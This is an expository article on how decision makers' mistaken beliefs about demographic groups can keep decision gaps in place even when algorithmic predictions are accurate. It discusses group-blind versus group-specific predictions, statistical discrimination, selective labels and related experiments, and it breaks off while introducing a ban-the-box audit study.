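# Disparate beliefs: how different expectations about groups keep outcome gaps in place when predictions are accurate

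## Group beliefs, predictions and unseen outcomes

Judges, lenders and employers make decisions about people whose future conduct they cannot see, and many of them expect members of one demographic group to do worse, on average, than members of another. This expectation is a *group belief*, and it may be accurate or greatly overestimate the difference. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses the term *disparate beliefs* for cases where a decision maker believes that two otherwise similar groups differ by at least some amount δ. These beliefs are a problem when δ exceeds the real difference. They can lead to unequal decisions even when the decision maker has an accurate prediction. They can also last for years, because the decision maker never sees how the people they turned away would have done.

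### From data to decision

Suppose a firm's hiring manager fills the same job many times a year. Before deciding whether to hire an applicant, the manager sees a file (schooling, experience, past jobs), the applicant's group (A or B), and a predicted score, which is software's estimate of the applicant's performance rating, out of 100, after a year. Two applicants, one from each group, have identical files and predicted scores of 70. People with this file are split equally between the groups, and their actual ratings would average 72 for group A and 68 for group B. The manager believes the averages are 75 and 65.

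The *true gap*, written Δμ, is the real difference in average outcome between people from the two groups with the same file, here 4 points. The *decision gap* is the difference in how the manager treats two people who differ only in group. Gillis and colleagues treat the decision as the manager's numerical estimate of the outcome, so the decision gap is one estimate minus the other. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference in the chance of a yes. A true gap above zero does not make a decision gap of the same size fair. Gillis and colleagues point out that the true gap may come from something the file leaves out, or from discrimination that shaped the outcomes.

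A *group-blind prediction* gives both applicants a score of 70, while a *group-specific prediction* gives one 72 and the other 68. The software does not decide alone. If it did, the first prediction would produce no decision gap and the second a gap of about 4 points. The manager's averages, 75 and 65, have a midpoint of 70, so a score of 70 gives the manager no reason to reconsider the difference between the two averages.

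This is one of several places where a gap can enter the chain from data to prediction to decision. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) splits the middle of the chain into a training algorithm, which turns past records into a scoring rule, and the scoring rule itself, which rates new applicants. Before training, someone has to choose the outcome to predict. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records hold re-arrests, which depend on reporting and on how heavily the police patrol an area. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch label bias. The inputs can also carry a gap. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. A scoring rule that relies on letters will then underrate those students,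 and only a rule with access to race can detect that they earn better college grades than their letters would suggest. The training sample may also leave people out. Finally, a person reads the score and can override it.

A gap in decisions may also have none of these causes. If one group had worse schools, its applications may be weaker on average, and even a faultless process will then produce a gap. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore treat the legal problem as one of identifying which part of the process produced a given gap. In the hiring case, the data and the software are sound and the manager introduces the gap, so an auditor who examined only the software would find nothing wrong. It is common for a person to make the decision with the help of a software prediction. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 count that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk assessment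 tools, and a judge still makes the decision.

### How a belief takes in new data

A *prior* is a belief before some new data arrive, and a *posterior* is the same belief after taking account of them. When both the belief and the data follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the posterior mean is a weighted average:

posterior mean = w × (average in the data) + (1 − w) × (prior mean), where w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

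Here n is the number of people whose outcomes were observed, σ² is the variance of individual outcomes around the group's average, and τ² is the variance of the prior, which measures how unsure the decision maker was initially. More data or a less certain prior raises w, and noisier outcomes lower it.

For the manager's belief about group B, the prior mean is 65 with a standard deviation of 5, so τ² is 25. Individual ratings vary around the group average with a standard deviation of 10, so σ² is 100. If the manager then sees ratings for four B employees with this file, and they average 68, the true figure, w is 100/200, or one half, and the posterior mean is 66.5. With 36 such employees, w would be 0.9 and the posterior mean 67.7. A more confident manager, with a prior standard deviation of 1, would move only to 65.1 after four ratings and to 65.8 after 36. A manager who sees no ratings of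 B employees stays at 65.

The rule describes an ideal reasoner who knows how noisy the data are, and people don't follow it exactly. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged whether the person in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Their judgments were right 61.8% of the time before and 66.2% after. The recommendations were right 76.3% of the time, so participants would have done much better by always following them. Their partial adjustment at least suggests that, in practice as well as in theory, a prior can persist after someone sees an accurate prediction.

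### Dislike, accurate belief and mistaken belief

Employers estimate a single applicant's skill by much the same arithmetic. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, write a worker's expected skill as (1 − γ) times the group's average plus γ times the worker's test score, where γ, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the test. The group's average therefore affects the estimate unless the test is perfectly reliable.

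Suppose both applicants take a work test with a reliability of 0.6, and both score 80. An employer who knows the true averages, 72 and 68, will expect 76.8 from the A applicant and 75.2 from the B applicant. An employer who believes in 75 and 65 will expect 78 and 74. Three quite different managers can now hire A and reject B:

| Manager | Expects of A | Expects of B | Bar for A | Bar for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
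| Dislikes working with Bs, has the averages right | 76.8 | 75.2 | 75 | 77 |
| No dislike, has the averages right | 76.8 | 75.2 | 76 | 76 |
| No dislike, has the averages wrong | 78 | 74 | 75 | 75 |

The manager in the top row practises *taste-based discrimination*, which the economist Gary Becker described in 1957. The employer finds dealing with a group unpleasant and demands more from its members to make up for it. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) models this taste as a higher hiring bar for one group. The other two managers use the same bar for everybody and differ only in what they expect, so they practise *statistical discrimination*, which is accurate in the middle row and inaccurate in the bottom one. With the right averages, the last manager would have hired both applicants. All three managers look the same from the outside, so it is hard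 to tell belief from taste.

The classic statistical theories assume accurate beliefs but differ on the source of the group difference. Edmund Phelps, in 1972, took a lower average in one group as given. Kenneth Arrow, in 1973, made it part of a self-fulfilling equilibrium: if employers expect little of a group, its members gain less from acquiring skills, so they acquire fewer, which makes the expectation accurate. Aigner and Cain showed that groups with equal averages can still fare differently when a test is less reliable for one of them. If both groups average 70 and the test's reliability is 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, employers should expect 76 from a member of the first group who scores 80 and 74 from a member of the second. For a score of 60, they should expect 64 and 66. The less reliable test hurts the group's high scorers and helps its low scorers, and the two groups' average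 pay is equal. The group as a whole loses only under some further condition, such as employers disliking risk or hiring only from the top of the range.

Researchers define discrimination differently. Aigner and Cain do not count Phelps's case of unequal averages as economic discrimination, since each group is paid, on average, what its output is worth. Bohren and colleagues call it discrimination whenever an evaluator treats two workers with identical signals differently because of their group, whatever the reason. The decision gap fits the second usage because it measures a difference in treatment without identifying the reason for it.

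Inaccurate statistical discrimination has been studied much less. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 65 discussed whether taste or belief caused the gap, 11 raised the possibility that beliefs were wrong, and 7 tested for it. Beliefs can be wrong for ordinary reasons. People exaggerate whatever sets a group apart, so someone who knows that Florida has more old people than other states may come to think that most Floridians are old. An employer may also be right about a group as a whole but not know that its stronger members are the ones who apply.

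One reason for the neglect is an argument made by Aigner and Cain. An employer who wrongly thinks that white workers are more productive than black workers will overpay the white workers, and competitors who make smaller mistakes will grow at that employer's expense. Aigner and Cain found mistaken beliefs an even less plausible explanation of lasting discrimination than prejudice, because a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction for the extra wages. They allowed one exception, when all current and potential employers make the same mistake.

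The argument works only if someone discovers the mistake or does better by avoiding it. Aigner and Cain assumed that employers could learn a worker's real skill by evaluating performance after hiring. Employers can do this only for the workers they hire, and if most firms share a low opinion of a group, there may be few places where anyone could see that the opinion is wrong. Competition may still correct the error, but firms have less evidence of it than the argument requires.

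### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave this problem its current name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome a model learns to predict. Labels are *selective* when an outcome is recorded only if an earlier decision went a certain way.

Their main example is bail. Defendants in jail cannot miss their court date and have little chance to commit another crime, so a court learns how defendants behave on release only when a judge releases them. Hiring has the same problem, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes, because nobody can observe the job performance of a candidate the firm did not hire. Medical researchers encountered the problem decades earlier and called it verification bias. Doctors establish for certain whether a disease is present only in the patients they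 choose to test, which distorts estimates of diagnostic accuracy. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on this distortion back to 1983.

In lending, repayment records exist only for applicants who were approved. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. The company could check the software's prediction when it expected a default on a loan an officer had approved, but not when it would have accepted an applicant an officer had refused. The uncertainty in any comparison between software and officers grows in proportion to the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the software would have accepted.

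Employers who think too well of a group hire its members and discover the mistake, but employers who think too badly of a group turn its members away, so the evidence that would correct the belief is never produced. Some evidence usually exists anyway because decision makers differ. For example, a defendant whom one judge would detain may come before another who releases people more readily. How much this helps depends on whether the strict judge sees and trusts the outcomes of the lenient judge's cases.

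### What "accurate" can mean

All this makes "the model is accurate" an ambiguous claim. It has at least three meanings, and the hiring case separates them.

A model can be accurate on average across both groups combined. The group-blind score of 70 is accurate in this sense because people with that file average 70, although the score is 2 points too low for the As and 2 points too high for the Bs.

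A model's predictions can be right on average within each group, as the group-specific scores of 72 and 68 are. This is a stronger property than being right on average across both groups combined, because anyone who knows the group averages and sizes can calculate the pooled average, but the pooled average isn't enough to recover the two group averages.

A model can also be accurate only for people like those the firm hired in the past. Suppose the firm hired B applicants with this file only when they interviewed very well, and kept no record of the interviews. Those hires average 74. A model trained on the firm's records will predict 74 for any B applicant with this file, and it will look accurate in every test against those records. But across all B applicants with this file, the prediction is 6 points too high on average.

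This last kind of accuracy is easy to mistake for the others because it is often the only kind anyone can measure. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes the practice of training and testing a model on accepted cases as if they were the whole population. Lenders sometimes use reject inference, filling in guessed outcomes for the applicants they refused, but the guesses rest on assumptions that lenders cannot check without the missing records. Liu and colleagues cite research in which testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) reports that bail models perform worse for the groups that courts have historically denied release. Mistaken beliefs about these groups are also the most likely to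 have gone unchallenged.

Much of the argument about disparate beliefs depends on which meaning is intended. A pooled average of 70 is compatible with a gap of 4, 10 or 40 points between the groups, so a manager can accept it and still believe that group A averages 75 and group B 65. Group-specific averages of 72 and 68 contradict that belief outright. An average of 74 for group B, drawn only from past hires, also contradicts it, but the manager can reply, correctly in this example, that those hires were exceptional.

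## How an accurate prediction can leave a gap in decisions unchanged

A manager who learns that people with a given file average 70 still has to estimate the separate averages for group A and group B. Gillis and colleagues built their model around this problem. They calculate the gap between the groups in the same decision-maker's choices with no prediction, with a group-blind prediction and with a group-specific prediction.

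### The model

Each person has recorded features (the file), belongs to group A or B, and has an outcome that nobody has observed yet. The decision maker estimates the outcome as a number and incurs a loss equal to the squared error, so an error of 4 points produces four times the loss of an error of 2. Under this loss, the best estimate is the mean of the outcome under the decision maker's current beliefs. Decisions therefore depend only on beliefs, not on dislike of either group.

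Write μA and μB for the true average outcomes of people with this file in the two groups, so that the true gap Δμ is μA − μB. If a share p of the people with this file belong to group A, their pooled mean is

M = p μA + (1 − p) μB

The decision maker doesn't know μA or μB and has a prior over both. An algorithm learns from the records of n past people, a fair sample of the population, so biased or selected data can't explain the results. If the algorithm cannot use group membership, it estimates M. If it can, it estimates μA for an applicant from A and μB for an applicant from B. The decision maker sees the estimate, knows which kind it is, and updates the prior as an ideal reasoner would.

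Without a prediction, the decision maker's estimate for each applicant is the prior mean for their group, so the gap in decisions equals the difference the decision maker already expected between the groups. The decision maker first revises the prior using an estimate of M if the prediction is group-blind, or an estimate of the applicant's own group average if it is group-specific.

Gillis and colleagues' Assumption 1 defines disparate beliefs. A decision maker has δ-disparate beliefs if

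E[μA − μB | M] ≥ δ for every value that M might take.

The decision maker would still expect group A to do better by at least δ after learning the exact pooled mean, whatever its value.

Requiring an expected difference of δ before any data arrive is not enough, because some people who meet this requirement would change their minds on learning the pooled mean, M. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that both groups average 75 or that group A averages 70 and group B averages 50. With equal group sizes, the expected difference is 10 points. But the manager would conclude that there is no difference after learning that the pooled mean is 75, or that the difference is 20 points after learning that it is 60. A group-blind prediction is an estimate of the pooled mean, so the definition has to rule out cases where the pooled mean settles whether the groups differ.

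### The level and the difference

The simplest case uses normal distributions. The two groups are equally common among people with the file, and the training data include n/2 people from each. Individual outcomes vary around their group's average with standard deviation σ. The manager's priors for μA and μB are independent, have the same standard deviation τ, and have means that differ by δ.

Any pair of group averages can be rewritten as a level, L = (μA + μB)/2, and a difference, D = μA − μB. Under the manager's prior,

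Cov(L, D) = ½ (Var μA − Var μB) = ½ (τ² − τ²) = 0

For normal distributions, zero covariance implies independence, so learning about the level doesn't change the manager's beliefs about the difference. With equal shares, the level is the pooled mean, which the group-blind prediction estimates. The manager therefore revises L but not D. The estimate becomes the revised level plus δ/2 for an A applicant and the revised level minus δ/2 for a B applicant, so the decision gap is still δ.

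With group-specific predictions, the manager applies the weighted average from the previous section to each group separately, with n/2 observations in each. Subtracting one posterior mean from the other, and averaging over the training samples that might have come up, gives

expected decision gap = (σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δμ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

This is a weighted average of the believed difference and the true one.

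Suppose σ = 10 and τ = 5, and both groups truly average 55, but the manager expects 60 for group A and 50 for group B. The gap is 10 points without a prediction. It is still 10 points with a group-blind prediction of 55, even if the algorithm learned from a million people. With group-specific predictions based on 20 people per group, the expected gap falls to 1000/600, or about 1.7 points. With 200 people per group, it falls to about 0.2.

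These figures are averages over possible training samples. With 20 people per group, the gap in any one sample will typically differ from 1.7 by two or three points, so it could easily be 4, or slightly in favour of group B. With 200 per group, the typical variation is about one point.

A group-blind prediction is useful to someone who is wrong about the overall level. A manager who expects 65 from one group and 55 from the other is, on average, 5 points too optimistic about people with this file. After seeing a group-blind prediction of 55 based on 40 people, the manager will estimate about 60.8 and 50.8. These estimates are closer to the truth on average, but the gap between them is still 10 points. The manager can even take the improvement as evidence of having used the software properly.

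### Automation and assistance

Removing group membership from an algorithm's inputs is a common way to make it fairer. If the algorithm decides alone, this works in the narrow sense that two people who differ only in group get the same decision. The usual objection is that ignoring a real difference between groups makes predictions slightly wrong for both. Gillis and colleagues prove two theorems showing that, when a person makes the final decision, removing group membership can reduce accuracy and also widen the gap.

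The first theorem shows that if the decision maker has δ-disparate beliefs, δ exceeds the true gap, and the training sample is large, then under assistance the decision gap is larger with the group-blind prediction than with the group-specific one. Under automation, the same conditions give a smaller gap with the group-blind prediction. The second theorem shows that removing group information also reduces accuracy in both settings, so the designer trades accuracy for a smaller gap under automation but gets both lower accuracy and a larger gap under assistance.

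The proof uses a result by the mathematician Joseph Doob that an ideal reasoner with enough data will come to believe the truth, except in cases with zero prior probability. A decision maker who receives increasingly accurate group-specific predictions ends up knowing μA and μB, so the gap approaches the true one. If the predictions are group-blind, the decision maker ends up knowing only M and, by Assumption 1, still expects a difference of at least δ.

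The hiring case from the previous section illustrates both theorems. The true averages are 72 and 68, the manager believes they are 75 and 65, and the training data cover 200 people per group. The error columns show the average squared error above 100, the unavoidable error from individual variation.

| Who decides | Gap, group-blind | Error, group-blind | Gap, group-specific | Error, group-specific |
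|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 4.25 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Manager with the prediction | 10 | 9.24 | 4.1 | 0.48 |

Without any prediction, this manager would have a gap of 10 and an error of 9. The group-blind prediction doesn't improve on this because the manager already had the level right.

The first theorem's condition that δ exceeds the true gap matters in practice. If a manager believes the groups are equal when the true gap is 4 points, their decisions will have no gap with a group-blind prediction, but an expected gap of 3.3 with group-specific predictions from 20 people per group. The decisions become more accurate and more unequal, as the traditional trade-off suggests. So whether a designer should include group depends on what the users already believe, which the designer usually doesn't know. Gillis and colleagues were suitably cautious when Gillis presented the work in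 2025, saying that leaving out group information may not reduce disparities and may increase them "in certain contexts". They have also tested the idea in a laboratory experiment.

Even a user with accurate beliefs may adjust a group-blind prediction by group. A manager who correctly believes that group A averages 72 and group B averages 68 will raise a group-blind score of 70 by 2 points for a member of A and lower it by 2 for a member of B. Morgan and Pass (2017), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, proved a general result of this kind for classifiers, which sort people into categories such as high and low risk. They call a classifier fair if, among people with the same true outcome, its results have the same distribution in every group. They call it fair for rational users if a user who cares only about outcomes loses nothing by ignoring group. They show that, when the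 true outcome is yes or no, a classifier can meet both conditions only if the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the features separate the two outcomes perfectly. The same holds approximately when the conditions are slightly relaxed.

Morgan and Pass cite figures that the news organisation ProPublica collected on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In those data, 56% of black defendants and 42% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If a classifier flags 70% of the people who would reoffend and 30% of those who would not, in both groups, then about 75% of flagged black defendants and 63% of flagged white defendants would go on to reoffend. A judge who knows these rates and detains people above a 70% risk will detain a flagged black defendant and release a flagged white one because of their race, even though the judge's beliefs are accurate. Gillis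 and colleagues add the case where the judge also overestimates the difference between the groups, which makes the gap in decisions larger than the outcomes could account for.

### When a pooled mean changes the gap

In the normal example, the level and the difference were independent because the groups had equal shares and the manager was equally unsure about both groups. If either condition fails, learning the pooled mean will usually change the expected difference, and may raise or lower it.

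Suppose first that the groups have unequal shares, with 80% of people with the file belonging to group A. The manager again expects averages of 60 and 50, which imply a pooled mean of 58. Both groups actually average 55, so a very large training sample shows a pooled mean of 55. Because most of the people are in group A, the manager attributes most of the shortfall to that group and revises the estimates to 56.5 and 49.1. The gap narrows from 10 points to about 7.4, but the estimate for group B, which was already too low, falls further. If both groups had averaged 61, the same reasoning would have widened the gap to about 12.6.

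Unequal certainty has a similar effect. Suppose the shares are equal, and the manager has known many As and few Bs, so the prior standard deviation is 1 for group A and 5 for group B. If the pooled mean is 53 when the manager expected 55, the manager lowers the estimate for group B much more than the estimate for group A. The new estimates are 59.8 for A and 46.2 for B, and the gap grows to 13.7 points, even if both groups actually average 53. A pooled mean of 57 would have narrowed it to 6.3. An accurate group-blind prediction can therefore increase the gap for a rational user, and will do so when the average for people with this file is lower than the manager expected and the manager is less sure about the group with the lower expected average. This combination seems realistic, since people often know less about groups they rarely hire.

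Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, found a medical version of the same problem. In their model, a doctor sees a prediction of how long a patient will survive. The algorithm learned from past patients but does not account for how they were treated, so the doctor must work out what the prediction implies about treatment. A prediction of two months is a reason to treat aggressively if the past patients received almost no treatment, but a reason to spare the patient aggressive treatment if they received the heaviest available.

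In the simulation, a typical patient survives 4 months plus 1 month for each unit of the drug. Past patients received 12 units on average, so the prediction is 16 months. A doctor who is sure that they received 12 units will attribute 12 months of survival to the drug and infer that each unit adds a month. Ten extra units would then add 10 months, and the doctor chooses the higher dose if it adds at least 5. A doctor who is sure that past patients received 30 units will infer that each unit adds only 0.4 months, so ten extra units would add only 4. This doctor chooses the lower dose, and the patient lives 10 months less than they would have with the higher one.

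Nyberg and colleagues ran simulations in which the doctor was uncertain about all these quantities and had one wrong prior at a time. When the wrong prior was about the drug's effect, the prediction corrected it and outcomes improved. When it was about how past patients had been treated, outcomes were sometimes worse than with no prediction at all, even though the algorithm was sound and the doctor reasoned correctly. This could happen because the prediction was a single number, the sum of several unknown quantities, and the doctor's prior determined which of them to revise. The manager who divides a pooled mean between two groups is in the same position. The simulations covered only one round of learning with synthetic data, so they show that this harm is possible but not how common it is.

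A manager who can compare many group-blind predictions may be able to work out the true gap between groups. Suppose two kinds of file differ only in a detail the manager considers irrelevant to performance, such as the town where the applicant went to school, and that 80% of people with the first file and 20% of people with the second belong to group A. If group A really did better by 10 points, the predictions for the two files would differ by 6. If they differ by only 2.4, the true gap must be 4. But this inference depends on the detail being irrelevant. A manager attached to the belief in a 10-point gap can always suppose that schools in the second town are better than expected, and that this has hidden the rest of the difference.

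### Certainty, distrust and dislike

Group-specific predictions don't always close the gap either. If the prior standard deviation is 1 instead of 5, the manager who expects 60 and 50 will still have an expected gap of 8.3 points after predictions from 20 people per group, and 3.3 points after 200. This manager would need very large samples to get close to the truth.

A manager with a dogmatic prior, which gives the truth no probability, will never learn the truth. One such manager is completely certain that the averages are 60 and 50. A less extreme one is open-minded about group B but rules out any average above 52. If the truth is 55, each new batch of data will push this manager's estimate closer to 52, where it will stop, and the gap will settle at about 3 points. To an observer, this manager would seem to be learning normally for quite some time. Doob's result does not guarantee convergence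 to the truth in such cases.

Distrust of the software has a similar effect. The formula for the gap assumes that the manager knows how much information each prediction is based on. A manager who treats a prediction based on 200 people per group as if it were based on 4 per group will have a gap of 5 points instead of 0.2. More data would still shrink this gap if the manager always discounted the sample size by the same proportion. But a manager may also suspect that the software is wrong in a way that more data would not fix, perhaps because its designers adjusted the scores. Suppose the manager thinks that each group's prediction may be off by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 5, which is as large as the uncertainty in the prior. The manager will then never give the prediction more than half the weight, and the gap will stay near 5 points even with a very large training sample.

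There is some evidence that such discounting happens. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023), a Queen's University working paper, cites a survey of criminal judges in Virginia. About 5% said they relied mainly on risk scores, 38% said they relied only on their own judgment, and 54% said they gave the two equal weight. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes early experiments that found both *algorithm aversion*, where people discount an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes even if it still beats the human alternative, and *algorithm appreciation*, where lay people give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

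Some users follow software recommendations more than the information in them justifies. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision maker for whom a mistake is worse if it went against the recommendation, because it may bring an audit or public criticism. Suppose a judge considers it three times as bad to release someone who commits a crime as to detain someone who would have behaved. The judge will then release anyone whose risk is 25% or less. Now suppose the judge considers a wrongful detention twice as bad if the software recommended release. For defendants with that recommendation, the judge's limit rises to 40%.

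This can remove a decision gap without changing the belief behind it. If the judge thinks that two defendants with the same file have risks of 14% and 34% because of their groups, the judge will treat them differently under the 25% limit but the same under the 40% limit. However, the judge will also ignore good reasons to depart from the recommendation, such as something a defendant said in court. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this makes decisions less efficient overall. If a user always follows the recommendation, decisions are effectively automated, and the theorems about assistance no longer apply.

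An accurate prediction can correct a manager's beliefs about a group without changing the manager's dislike of it. If a manager believes that group A averages 60 and group B averages 50, when both average 55, and also takes 3 points off every B applicant's estimate out of dislike, the gap without a prediction is 13 points. Group-specific predictions based on 200 people per group would reduce the part due to belief from 10 points to 0.2, but the 3 points due to dislike would remain. In an experiment by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) with HR and banking professionals from Italy and Germany, a "fair" AI reduced gender bias in hiring and lending decisions but did not remove the influence of the participants' existing biases. That remaining influence could come from strongly held prior beliefs or from dislike.

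### Better scores for individuals

So far the prediction has been an estimate of an average, either for everyone with a certain file or for one group among them. A work test or an interview adds new information about one person. By Aigner and Cain's formula, the predictions for two applicants from different groups with the same score differ by (1 − γ) times the believed difference between the groups, where γ is the test's reliability. If the believed difference is 10 points, the predictions differ by 4 points when the reliability is 0.6 and by 1 point when it is 0.9. The manager's opinion of the two groups hasn't changed, and the full 10-point difference will still apply to the next applicant who has no test score.

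Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025) show in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* that better information about individuals is guaranteed to narrow gaps due to mistaken beliefs only under stringent conditions. They divide the effect of better information on a group's average pay into two parts. One part comes from assigning workers to more suitable jobs, and it is never negative. The other comes from employers giving less weight to their prior beliefs about the group. This part is zero or positive for a group that employers underrate, and zero or negative for a group that they overrate.

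The first part can widen a gap. Suppose half of the workers in each of two groups are skilled. Employers know this about group A but think that only 10% of group B are skilled. A routine job yields 1 from any worker. A demanding job yields 2 from a skilled worker and nothing from an unskilled one. If employers have no information about individuals, every worker is worth 1 to them, and the groups earn the same. Employers then start using a test that is right 80% of the time. Group A workers who pass have an 80% chance of being skilled, so they get the demanding job and earn 1.6. Those who fail keep the routine job, and average pay in group A rises to 1.3. Employers think group B workers who pass have only a 31% chance of being skilled, which is too low for the demanding job, so everyone in group B stays in routine work and earns 1. The test is equally accurate for both groups but creates a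 pay gap of 0.3. The employers' low opinion of group B had no effect on anyone's job before the test, but now it keeps group B workers who pass out of the demanding job. A perfect test would remove this gap, so partial information is worse for equality here than either no information or full information.

Khan reaches a related conclusion about yes-or-no decisions. In the model, a loan applicant has a true risk of default between 0 and 1, and the software's score equals this risk plus random noise. White and minority applicants have the same distribution of risk, and the scores are unbiased. The loan officer adds a fixed penalty to the scores of minority applicants and refuses anyone whose total is above a cutoff. The officer therefore refuses minority applicants at lower software scores than white applicants. The penalty may come from dislike or a mistaken belief.

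If the cutoff is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the officer approves about 58% of white applicants with a true risk of 0.45 and 42% of minority applicants with the same risk, a gap of 16 percentage points. Better software that reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 widens the gap to 68 points. With perfect scores, the officer would approve all of these white applicants and refuse all of the minority ones. Some minority applicants had been approved only because noise made their scores low enough to pass the stricter cutoff. Khan calls these applicants "saved by randomness".

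For applicants further from the cutoff, the gap shrinks instead. At a true risk of 0.3, the same improvement in the software reduces the gap from 13 points to about 2, because a precise score now puts almost everyone below both cutoffs. Khan found that more precise scores tend to increase overall discrimination when many applicants have risks close to the cutoff, and can reduce it when most do not.

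In both Khan's model and that of Gillis and colleagues, a person can introduce a gap into decisions based on sound predictions. Khan assumes that a loan officer applies the same penalty to a group however good the scores become. That assumption is reasonable if the penalty reflects dislike. If it reflects a mistaken belief, an ideal reasoner who knew how precise the scores were would reduce it, because the group average adds less information when an individual's score is more precise. With perfect scores, the penalty would be zero. Khan accepts this and says the model describes the short run, when officers may not know that the software has improved, get little feedback and decide quickly. In Gillis and colleagues' model, the decision maker updates correctly from the start, and the gap remains because the group-blind prediction contains no information about the difference between groups.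 Their result is therefore harder to dismiss as inattention. Khan's is closer to what a bank would see, which is a gap that grows soon after it installs better software.

Cutoffs also limit what group-specific predictions can achieve. With 200 people per group, the manager who began with 60 and 50 ends up at about 55.1 and 54.9. If the bar for hiring is exactly 55, the A applicant still gets the job and the B applicant still doesn't, but fewer applicants are now in this position. An applicant's group previously determined the decision for every file with a true average within 5 points of the bar, and now it does so only for files within a tenth of a point.

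Suppose a bank's approval gap grows after it installs new software. The John Deutsch Institute's *On Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), which summarises a later policy paper by Khan, warns that the growth alone does not reveal whether the cause is the training data, the staff who override the scores or a change in the cutoff. The bank would probably suspect the software first, but retraining the model would only address a problem with the training data.

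## What people do when they are given predictions or denied information

In an experiment, researchers can change the prediction and hold everything else fixed, so they can separate causes that a bank cannot. Gillis and colleagues ran one to test their theorems about group-blind and group-specific predictions.

### Guessing maths scores

The experiment used data from 396 people, 207 men and 189 women, who had answered six maths questions for an earlier study. The women did better on average. Gillis and colleagues chose 24 of the 396 people, 12 of each gender, and made a profile of each showing their gender, age and whether they had a four-year college degree. They then recruited 1,241 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to guess the scores of up to 12 people each, which produced 14,248 guesses. The participants' pay depended on the squared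 error of each guess, as the decision maker's loss does in the model.

Next to each profile, participants saw an average score for other test-takers. There were six versions of this average, which differed in how closely the other test-takers resembled the person in the profile and in whether men and women were averaged together. When Gillis and colleagues registered the experiment in advance, they planned these numbers of participants:

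| Average score shown | Men and women together | Men and women separately |
|---|---|---|
| All test-takers | 125 | 125 |
| Test-takers in the same age range | 375 | 375 |
| Test-takers in the same age range with the same education | 125 | 125 |

The main test was whether women's ratings, relative to men's, would be higher among participants who saw separate averages.

The 24 profiles had the same mix of ages and education for both genders, but among all test-takers, fewer women than men had degrees. For the main result, Gillis and colleagues therefore weighted each profile by how common such people were among the test-takers. With this weighting, participants who saw blind averages rated women lower than men in all three versions, although the difference shrank as the averages became more detailed. Among participants who saw separate averages, the difference was statistically indistinguishable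 from zero. Since the women had scored higher, these participants probably still underrated women somewhat, as people would if they combined the averages with their prior beliefs.

The result changes when every profile counts equally, which compares men and women of similar age and education. Participants who saw blind averages rated men and women about the same. Those who saw separate averages rated women higher, so the extra information widened the gap. It also made the guesses more accurate, because the women in this sample outscored comparable men. The difference came largely from women with degrees, particularly older ones.

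Both results can hold because people can underrate a group without rating any of its members below someone with the same profile. Suppose participants guess 70 for anyone with a degree and 50 for anyone without one, and 60% of men but only 40% of women have degrees. The average guess will be 62 for men and 58 for women. Gillis and colleagues trace their weighted result to a mistake of this kind. Participants did not realise that the link between education, age and maths scores differed between men and women. They showed little sign of open bias, which would have led them to rate women below men with similar profiles.

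This makes the experiment a less direct test of the theorems than it first appears. The theorems cover decision makers who overestimate the gap between people with the same file. These participants expected roughly no gap on that comparison, when there was a real one in women's favour. The updating formula predicts that separate averages will then widen the gap, and they did. So the experiment is good evidence that people learn about a group difference from predictions that contain it, but much weaker evidence that such predictions would shrink an exaggerated belief, especially one held for years. The 2023 paper also describes its analysis as preliminary. The abstract of Gillis's 2025 talk claims only that the experiment confirms that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness.

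### Hiding criminal records

When employers lack information about individuals, they can rely more on their beliefs about groups. "Ban the box" laws deliberately withhold some of this information. They remove the question about criminal convictions from job applications, so employers can't ask it until later in the hiring process. Supporters hoped the laws would help black men in particular, because black men are more likely to have criminal records.

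Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by submitting about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men for entry-level jobs in New Jersey and New York City, mostly at restaurant and retail chains. They sent some before the laws took effect in 2015 and some after. Each store received a pair of similar applications, one with a distinctively black name and one with a distinctively white name. They randomly assigned whether each applicant had a felony conviction.

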